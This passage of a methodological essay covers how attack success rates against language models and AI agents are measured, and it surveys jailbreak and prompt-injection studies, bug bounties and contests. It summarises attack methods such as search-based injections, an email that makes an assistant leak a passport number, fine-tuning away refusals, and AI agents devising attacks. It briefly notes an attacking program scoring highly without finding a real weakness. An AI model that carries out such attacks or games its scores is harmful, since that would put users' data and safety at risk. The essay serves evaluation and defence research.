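Now suppose that the requests are sound and the attempts equal. The judge can still spoil the comparison. Call the share of real successes that the judge recognises its true positive rate (TPR), and the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes its false positive rate (FPR). Real successes make up a share α of all responses and failures the remaining 1 − α, so on average

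ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true success probability, 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On system A, though, its errors are mostly missed successes, and on system B they are mostly false alarms. Their figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for A, and 0.90 and 0.30 for B. The measured rates are then

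- A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

B looks much less safe, although the attack works equally well on both. If B never complied and the judge's false-alarm rate stayed the same, B would still have an ASR of 30%.

Testers who know both error rates can undo the damage by solving for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, as it should. But the correction needs separate error rates for each system and each kind of attack, so people have to check a sample of responses from each. Jailbreak studies seldom report these error rates, and the omission can change how models rank. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

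Two studies from 2026 suggest that such errors are common. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacks and responses fixed and changed only the judge. It used Garak, an open-source program that runs known attacks against a model and judges the replies mostly by simple rules, such as searching for certain phrases. Garak's own judge and a language-model judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. In those 22 categories, a third model used as a referee agreed with the language-model judge 89% of the time and with Garak's rules 72% of the time, though the rules did better in four of them. Changing the judge could raise or lower the reported ASR by up to 33 percentage points.

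*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic about safety judges. It compares the verdicts of four established judges with human labels for 6,642 responses that four open models gave under several attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Polling several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

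The two results are less contradictory than they look. In the second study, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This saved them from reading thousands of plain refusals but removed the cases that are easy to judge, so the judges' accuracy over all responses would probably be higher. Erez and colleagues kept the easy cases, but their "accuracy" is mostly agreement with another AI model. They compared that model's labels with a person's on just 200 responses, and the two agreed 93% of the time.

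A judge's false alarms inflate ASR most when a test allows many attempts, because the formula for repeated attempts applies to the judge's mistakes as well as to the attack. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless responses. With 392 attempts per request, a model that refused everything would therefore have an ASR of about 98%. Mistakes on similar responses probably aren't independent, so the real effect should be smaller, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same pattern. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a request and can run up to 10,000 trials, had the highest ASR. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses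 per request before counting it as a success.

Their correction can only lower a rate, because nobody looked for successes the first judge missed. The human labels also recorded whether the model was trying to comply, so code that didn't run could still count as harmful.

### When a success rate is evidence of danger

In a preprint, Kaur uses a *likelihood ratio* to measure how much a test result should change someone's mind about a system's safety. The ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptably safe. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

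Let q₁ be the probability that an attack strategy succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. A success multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by q₁ / q₀, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose the strategy succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A failure then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, so a tester who started at even odds should lower the probability to 10%. If the strategy succeeds against 90% of both, neither a failure nor a success should change her estimate, because the ratios 0.1 / 0.1 and 0.9 / 0.9 both equal 1.

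| Success rate on unsafe systems | Success rate on safe systems | Probability of "unsafe" after a failure | Probability of "unsafe" after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 40% | 51% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% | 50% |

All three rows start from even odds. Kaur chose the success rates to show how the calculation works and did not take them from measurements of any real attack.

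A system can be safe even if an attack on it succeeds nine times out of ten, because a "success" is whatever the test records as one. If the test prompts are about harmless topics such as dating apps, or the judge labels nonsense as compliance, or the responses contain nothing that a library book doesn't, then safe systems will fail the test as often as unsafe ones.

An attack that succeeds against every model can still be worth knowing about, because a developer who sees her own model produce working malware learns that it can. Kaur treats whether a model can produce an output as a separate question with its own likelihood ratio. If a strategy has a 5% chance of producing a false finding, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 20. One reproduced example is therefore strong evidence that a weakness exists, even though a high ASR is weak evidence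 that the system is worse than an acceptable one.

To measure q₁, testers need a *positive control*, a reference model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe enough. If the system under test detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, the rate from the positive control will make a failed attack look more reassuring than it is.

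An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial of the strategy, not a hundred. A second trial would require starting from scratch, preferably with a different person. Counting the messages as independent trials would make one failed campaign look like overwhelming evidence of safety.

### Clean tests and rare harms

Many safety tests use a fixed list of requests, and developers find it reassuring when none of them produces a harmful response. How reassuring it should be depends on how rare the harm is. If each request has probability p of producing a harmful response, the chance that n independent requests produce none is (1 − p)^n.

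AdvBench, a widely used list, has 520 requests. A system with a harm rate of 1% would pass all of them only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. Kaur calculates that the system would pass 59% of the time at a rate of 0.1%, and 95% of the time at a rate of 0.01%. A tester who sees no harm in 520 requests can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%. A system with a rate of 0.57% would give about 5,700 harmful responses to a million such requests.

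Lengthening the list of requests helps only slowly. To keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5%, a tester needs 299 requests if the harm rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and almost 30,000 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. No list of practical length is long enough to test for a harm where one response in a hundred thousand would be too many.

A search-based attack can avoid this problem if it distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. With the illustrative success rates of 0.9 against unsafe systems and 0.1 against safe ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean requests in a test to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. This supports the previous section's case for strong attacks, but only if someone has measured both success rates.

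The calculations for fixed lists also assume that the requests are independent, but many lists consist of variations on a few themes. If 520 requests fall into groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the list contains about as much information as 274 independent requests. Drawing several responses to each request causes a similar problem. In its report on Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 requests had produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had drawn five responses to each request, or 1,640 in all, but the report didn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received one.

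### From the test's conditions to real attackers

A clean test covers only requests like those in it, even if it includes a huge number of them. In Kaur's extreme example, all the harm comes from requests that users send all the time but the test almost never samples, so the test can come back clean however long it runs. To see how much test requests can differ from what users send, Kaur compared two popular lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. Requests within the lists resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This doesn't prove that the lists are unrealistic, because the messages were mostly ordinary use, and a good list of attacks should look different from ordinary use. A comparison with real attacks would need a large public collection of them, and Kaur knows of none.

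An attack success rate also applies only to attackers with the means used in the test. Suppose that people had checked every verdict behind the 0.89 for Generation Exploitation, and that every request on the list was harmful. The rate would then be a valid estimate of how often someone gets a harmful response from Llama 2 if they can change its sampling settings, draw 392 responses to each request and use a scoring program to pick the best. Anyone who downloads the model can do this. A person typing into a commercial chatbot usually can't change those settings, and may lose the account long before 392 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often got accounts suspended.

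The chatbot user has a different C, and so a different estimand. The 0.89 does not estimate it, just as a two-year survival rate does not estimate three-year survival. A tester could write the chatbot user's conditions into a new threat model and measure that rate, but she would first have to know how many tries such people make, what they ask for and when they give up.

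## Laboratory experiments with automated attacks

In laboratory experiments, researchers can change an attacker's resources one at a time and measure the effect on the attack success rate. They have varied the number of attempts, the feedback the attacker receives, the attacking model and the amount of human help. Some also report how many queries or how much computing time an attack took, which readers can compare with what an attacker might gain. These experiments can't show when a person typing into a chatbot would give up.

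### Twelve defences under attack

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The defences work in four ways:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the model's prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any text from outside.
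- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a second model to label text as safe or unsafe.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still takes the same actions, text from outside probably caused them.

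Nasr and colleagues chose among gradient methods, reinforcement learning, human attackers, and a genetic search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, using the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient method 96%. Reinforcement learning also broke Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case tested. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks, and the genetic search raised it to 96%.

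These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests mostly followed each defence's original paper and so used different tasks. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, which makes their judging better than that of many jailbreak studies. The checks were justified because one attacking program had found a way to score highly without showing any weakness in the defence.

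The attackers had ample computing power because the aim was to learn whether the defences hold at all. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours. They leave it to future work to find out how little computing power such attacks could use.

The attackers also had feedback and model access that someone outside the company would normally lack. When the genetic search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The reinforcement learning attacker used a closed-source model with no safety training, and its score against Data Sentinel depended partly on the probability that the defence's own model assigned to its secret key.

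With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any details of how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full details. Keeping the details secret helped a little in this case, but most attacks still succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed in most of the study's scenarios. These defences suit only a limited range of tasks, but their exclusion means the study doesn't prove that every defence fails.

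### What the searches cost

The clearest evidence on how many queries an automated attack needs comes from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles things like email, chat messages and travel bookings. The automated search ran on 80 cases, with at most 800 queries each. For two of the four models tested, the table compares the search with a fixed attack, a standard injection that comes with AgentDojo. The medians count only the cases where the search succeeded.

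| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
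| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

These searches took few queries for a study that assumed a well-resourced attacker. Half of the successful searches against the undefended Gemini agent needed 13 queries or fewer, which a person could type in an afternoon. GCG, by comparison, needs hundreds of thousands. The query counts exclude the computation used by the attacking model, Gemini 2.5 Pro at its highest reasoning setting, which wrote eight new candidates at each step.

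A tester who tried only the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini would have seen 0% in every row and might have concluded that the model needed no further defence. The search succeeded in about half to four fifths of the same cases. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would raise GPT-5 Mini's rates to the level of the others, but they didn't test this. Small differences in the table mean little, because a single case changes a rate by more than a percentage point.

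An opportunistic attacker who only copied the fixed injection, however, would have failed against PIGuard or MELON, which both cut that attack's success rate on Gemini from 30% to 0%. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But filters can also make an agent much less useful, as the Gemini agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and only 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard.

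### People against the search program

The human part of the study was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It set 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, with ten models and five defences. Competitors typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, and tried again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter successful injections earned more points, so competitors had a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked.

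According to Nasr and colleagues, at least one human competitor succeeded in every scenario, while the search program succeeded in 69% of the 29 it attempted. This compares one run of the program with usually a few hundred people per scenario. They expect that several independent runs would have improved the program's results considerably, because those results varied a lot from run to run.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two. A good automated search was therefore roughly as effective as a motivated individual, at least among people willing to attempt every scenario in a prize competition.

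Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, about one submission in 500 worked. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% worked without Spotlighting and 44% worked with it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably has more to do with who entered each challenge and how much practice they had. A rate per submission depends on the participants' skill and persistence as well as the strength of the defence, and beginners or people who resubmit the same text can lower it.

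The competitors also worked under easier conditions than someone who plants text on a web page. They could see what the agent was doing, lost nothing when an attempt failed, and did not risk being banned or prosecuted.

### Tailoring an attack and repeating it

A tester can spend extra effort on tailoring an attack to its target or on repeating the same attack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried both on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and described the tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025.

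The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time against one model. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace. On workplace tasks they had set aside, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and chat environments, which suggests that an attacker who knows the model may need to know little else about the victim's set-up. People developed these attacks, so the increase from 11% to 81% shows the value of adapting to a target rather than of automation.

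To measure the effect of repetition, CAISI took five malicious tasks and ran each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%, by the formula given earlier. The attacks must therefore have had very different chances of success. Judging by the two averages, nearly half of the attacks that failed once would also fail 25 times.

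Nasr and colleagues found a similar limit with a different method. Their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. In both experiments, repetition helped at first, but the remaining cases needed a different idea or perhaps a fresh start.

Whether 25 attempts are realistic depends on how the attack reaches the agent. Sending the same person 25 suspicious emails risks alerting them. An attacker who puts one injection on a popular web page gets an attempt each time somebody's agent reads it, but mostly on different victims. The 57% figure is more useful for this second attacker because it is closer to the share of victims she can expect to hijack.

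An average success rate also does not show what an attacker gains. CAISI's overall rate of 57% gives equal weight to five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to copying a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script, which could enable further attacks, worked often, while the attack on the files worked much less often.

### The gap between attacker and target

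Many automated attacks use one language model to jailbreak another, so their success depends on both models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured attack success for more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The 29 targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker used four methods to try to get answers to 50 harmful requests. All four methods imitate human persuasion to some extent and need only the target's replies. Each method had up to 25 attempts per request, and the study used the best method's success rate for each pair.

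Models with safety training often refuse to act as attackers. Panfilov and colleagues removed these refusals from 22 open models by training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples. Real attackers with some technical skill and an open model can do the same.

They used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, as a rough measure of capability. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were generally harder to break. For each pair, Panfilov and colleagues calculated

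gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which turns a percentage into a number with no upper or lower limit. For a typical target, their fitted curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target have equal MMLU-Pro scores, the predicted success rate is 31%. For an attacker that scores 62% and a target that scores 80%, the predicted rate is about 9%. If the two models swap roles, it rises to 68%.

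The curve suggests that any attack success rate will go out of date as attacking models improve. A company might test its chatbot in January with the best attacking model available and get a reassuring result. If a much stronger open model comes out in June, attackers become more capable without learning anything new, and the January result underestimates what they can do. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems after such releases.

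How well a target resists also depends on its safety training, which MMLU-Pro doesn't measure. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the number of successful human attacks on 13 leading models did not consistently follow capability. The competition tested prompt injection, whereas Panfilov and colleagues studied jailbreaks, so both results can be right. A model that is better at following instructions might recognize a disguised harmful request but still follow an injected instruction.

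Panfilov and colleagues also use their curve to forecast that human red-teamers will succeed less often as models improve. I would put much less weight on this forecast than on their measurements, which do not depend on it. The forecast represents a human attacker by an assumed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, and people who jailbreak models learn from one success to the next in a way that these attacking programs did not.

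In a smaller experiment, Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacking model fixed and changed the model that graded its attempts during the search. The choice of grader made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted, but a better grader raised the success rate when only the top-rated attempt counted. A chatbot user can try all 25, but someone with one chance to plant an injection needs to know which attempt is best.

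### Agents that run the search

Until recently, a person had to invent the attack algorithm, even if a program ran it. Several experiments have tested whether AI agents can also invent these algorithms.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the description and code of 75 defences for image classifiers and asked them to produce images that defeated each one. Of these, 24 came from a self-study course and had tidy code written for teaching. The other 51 used the often messy code that researchers had published with their papers. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the research defences. The agent that did best on the research defences broke 21% of them but only 54% of the course defences, so results on the course defences alone would have ranked the two agents in the wrong order. Giving an agent the published paper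 that explained how to break a defence hardly helped.

Those results date from March 2025, and agents have become far more capable since. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 develop GCG-type gradient attacks. The agent had working code for 33 earlier methods, a record of their results, and a computing cluster. It ran 100 experiments in a row, each time proposing a new method, writing the code, testing it and reading the results.

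One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that works as a filter for other models. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best earlier method got past the filter 48% of the time. The best methods from two separate runs of the agent reached 75% and 80%. The agent also developed methods on unrelated models, with random text as the goal, and these broke the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. These tests only required making the model print one particular word, which is much simpler than getting an agent to steal data.

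Each attack on the filter had a computing budget of 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. A data-centre chip that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 17 minutes, which would cost less than a dollar at a rental price of $3 an hour. In that setting, the 100 development experiments together had a third of the budget of a single final attack. These figures leave out the cost of running Claude, which may well have been larger.

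However, the attacks require the target's weights, so nobody could run them directly against a model available only through a company's website. The agent also relied heavily on earlier human work. Most of its progress came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and its best result was far worse when it started with only GCG and an internet connection than when it had the full library. The researchers have released the attacks and code, so others can start from a better library than the agent had.

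*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that did not require access to the model's weights. Attacking agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 searched for weaknesses in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running on three models from Chinese companies. Before each attack, the attacking agent had to write down why it expected the attack to work and what result would disprove that explanation. It kept an explanation only after several tests had supported it. The researchers then stopped the search and used the surviving explanations to write one attack for each new case, with no feedback or second try.

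These single attempts succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival search methods. Discovery took between 28 and 100 test attacks for each of the 18 combinations of agent, model and task set. Each attack was limited to ten minutes, so even 100 would take less than 17 hours. Part of the lead may come from a difference in models, because the rival methods used a different one, Qwen 3.7 Max, to discover their attacks.

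Mao and colleagues also replayed the attacks published by the creators of the three task sets, without any search, which is more informative about ordinary attackers. Averaged over the same 18 combinations, these attacks succeeded about 37% of the time. They did better than all five rival methods and, on one of the three task sets, slightly better than the new agent. Attacks published with a test fit its cases better than a prompt from a forum would, but the result is still a reason not to assume that search always gives an attacker much more than copying does.

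The experiment also shows why an agent's success rate during a search is a poor guide to its success on new cases. When Mao and colleagues removed the component that regularly reviewed the agent's explanations, success during discovery barely changed, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new cases fell by almost 18 percentage points. Without these reviews, the agent learned less that it could apply elsewhere.

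### How much skill and money an attacker still needs

Together, *Claudini* and *Agent Hacks Agents* provide strong evidence that agents can replace much of the specialist work of designing an attack. They provide less evidence about what beginners could do, because experienced researchers chose the targets, built the test environments and supplied the judges. To test how much skill matters, researchers could give the same agent to people with different backgrounds and compare how far they got. A beginner might struggle to set up a safe copy of the target or to notice that the agent was cheating on its own score. She would also need an agent that didn't refuse to help, and a commercial provider could close her account.

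Even so, automated attacks do seem to be getting cheaper. Some searches now take a few dozen queries, and some gradient attacks may need less than a dollar's worth of computing. Defenders can no longer assume that automated attacks are too expensive for ordinary criminals. Criminals still may not use them, since a cheap attack can be a poor way to make money. A later section covers what real attackers have been observed doing with AI.

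Experiments can estimate the cost of finding an attack, which is one of the quantities in the theory section's profit condition. If the deployed system resembles the one tested, they can also roughly estimate the share of targets that fall victim. They don't measure how much each victim is worth, how many people an attacker can reach before somebody stops her, or how many people would find the resulting profit attractive.

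### Google's prompt-injection tests

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes how a developer can build a test around a particular threat. The attacker in Google's test wants private information from someone's conversation with an AI assistant. A fictitious user mentions something like a passport number, then asks the assistant to summarise the latest email. The attacker controls that email and succeeds if the assistant sends the private information to the attacker's address.

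Google uses three automated searches to write the email:

- Actor Critic has a language model suggest injections and revise them according to the probability that the attack will succeed, which the target system supplies.
- Beam Search makes random additions to a simple injection and keeps those that raise this probability.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which other researchers designed for jailbreaks, sees only the target's written replies. Google adapted it to look for security failures instead of harmful text.

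The first two methods help Google find weaknesses efficiently, but an outsider would not normally receive the probabilities they use. The third is closer to what an attacker with her own account could do. The post gives no success rates, but separate rates for the three methods would let readers see how much of the danger depends on inside information.

The test treats the attacker's knowledge more realistically. Google measures each finished injection on varied conversations that the attacker hasn't seen, so an injection has to work whatever the user has been talking about. This rules out attacks that succeed only because the search fitted them to one conversation, and favours reusable attacks that would be worth sending to many people.

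The test, which Google calls estimating risk, covers only the step after the assistant has opened the email. To estimate how many users will lose data, Google would also need to know how often attackers send such emails, how many get past the spam filter, and how often people ask the assistant to read them. Its engineers could learn some of this from Google's mail and security records, which a search program cannot access.

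## Contests, bug bounties and timed expert testing

Companies and governments also pay people to attack AI systems. A *bug bounty* offers money to people who report flaws, while a contest usually ranks participants by how many they find. Either can show how much human effort an attack takes, provided someone records failed attempts as well as successful ones.

### Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

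*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty on two filters that Anthropic had built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checked the user's messages, and the other checked the model's reply as it appeared and could cut it off partway.

Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 people based on their experience, free time and "demonstrated ethical judgment", and about 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions its jailbreak got the model to answer. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic told participants how the system was designed.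 For most of the programme, it also told them which answers in a report had passed and let them revise the report once.

None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers, and only nine contained more than six. Under a stricter standard that required about as much detail as a model without safeguards gives, no report contained more than five. However, the filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could hardly have used them in a product.

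Anthropic didn't count one report that had seemed to succeed completely, because the filter itself had worked. A software fault had let participants read up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a reply, though the answers would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), no participant got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid out $55,000 in total.

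The measured effort behind that universal jailbreak depends on which participants are counted. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats. All 13,960 people who tried the demo spent more than 10,000 hours. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later described a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak. That description appears to combine the first bounty with the public demo.

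*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four systems, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants accessed each model through its API and faced eight questions, with the same half-score threshold. The paper defines a *high-risk vulnerability* as an attack that gets more than five of the eight answers. The last column of the table shows how many attacks got all eight.

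| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The counts are small, so the falling rate may not reflect steady progress. If attempts are independent, 198,000 of them would produce at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time even if the final system were no better than the third, and about 12% of the time if it were no better than the first. The bounty is therefore weak evidence that the final system, which is much cheaper to run, is stronger than the third.

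The participants who found the four universal jailbreaks on the first system reported spending an average of 27 hours, and the one found on the second system took 100 hours. These figures exclude the time spent by participants who failed. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and made roughly 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, the 695,000 attempts on the first system would have taken about 6,100 hours, or about 1,500 hours per universal jailbreak. An attacker as skilled as the successful participants might plan for 27 hours, but a company hiring typical participants should expect to pay for many more.

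### What no success in 3,000 hours means

Anthropic usually describes the first bounty as more than 3,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. To see what this implies, suppose that participants as a group find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in H hours is then

e^(−λH)

This chance falls to 5% when λH = ln 20, or about 3. If testers find nothing in H hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/H. For 3,000 hours, the bound is about one success per 1,000 hours.

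The result is less reassuring than the number of hours makes it seem. If finding a universal jailbreak took 1,000 hours on average, a hundred attackers who each spent ten hours would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, which they could then share. The result of the 1,736 hours of testing on Anthropic's final system is consistent with a higher rate, about one per 580 hours.

The estimate of H is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and participants' own reports to estimate the effort in the first bounty at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that this estimate may be too high. With 4,720 hours, the bound would be one success per 1,570 hours.

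A single success only raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so one success in the demo's 3,700 hours gives an upper bound of one per 780 hours. The demo's result is statistically much like the bounty's, even though the filters held there.

The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem, because people differ in skill. A bounty might have 150 people working for 20 hours each, or 3,000 hours in all. If one person in a hundred could break the system in 20 hours and the rest never could, there is a 22% chance that none of the 150 has the skill and the organisers see no successes. They might then announce a bound of at most one success per 1,000 hours, even though someone with the skill would need only 20.

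A bound for people is therefore useful alongside the bound for hours. With no success among 183 active participants, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per person is about 3/183, or 1.6%. Up to one or two in every hundred similar people might have succeeded given the same amount of time.

People also learn as they work, so one hour from each of 100 beginners is not equivalent to 100 hours from one person. The estimated 4,720 hours spent on the first bounty average about 26 per active participant, far less than the 100 hours that went into the universal jailbreak on the second system in the table. If an attack needs 100 hours of one person's work, adding more people who each stop after 26 hours won't find it.

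### Contests on agents

In contests to attack AI agents, a participant usually needs to cause only one forbidden action, so successes number in the thousands. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, without knowing which model they were attacking. The 44 scenarios used simulated tools. In one, the model acted as a medical clerk and had to protect other patients' records. In another, it acted as a shopping assistant and had to refuse to buy a gun for a 14-year-old.

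The $171,800 prize fund rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model. Participants saw the agents' replies immediately. An automated judge gave a quick verdict, and human experts handled appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every behaviour tested.

These figures give a success rate of 3.4%. Zou and colleagues also report an average of 12.7%, which is probably higher because they divide by sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. Someone who hides instructions in a real web page gets less feedback than a contestant and may succeed much less often than 27.1% of the time.

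OpenAI's o3 entered the contest late, after participants had practised for weeks on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against o3.

The contest also produced attacks that other people could reuse. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the best and replayed them. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models. The attacks also worked on two models not in the contest.

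Gray Swan held a follow-up contest on indirect prompt injection in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and usually keep that action out of its final message to the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email gets an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract as read and leave it out of its summary.

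About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. For a company expecting thousands of attempts, those 13 scenarios matter more than the 0.5% rate, which might be more useful to a user worried about one random attack.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single injection. Attackers could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to switch off extra filters. These conditions favour the attacker, but the rates are per attempt and beginners' attempts lower them, so they aren't an upper bound for a skilled person with the same access.

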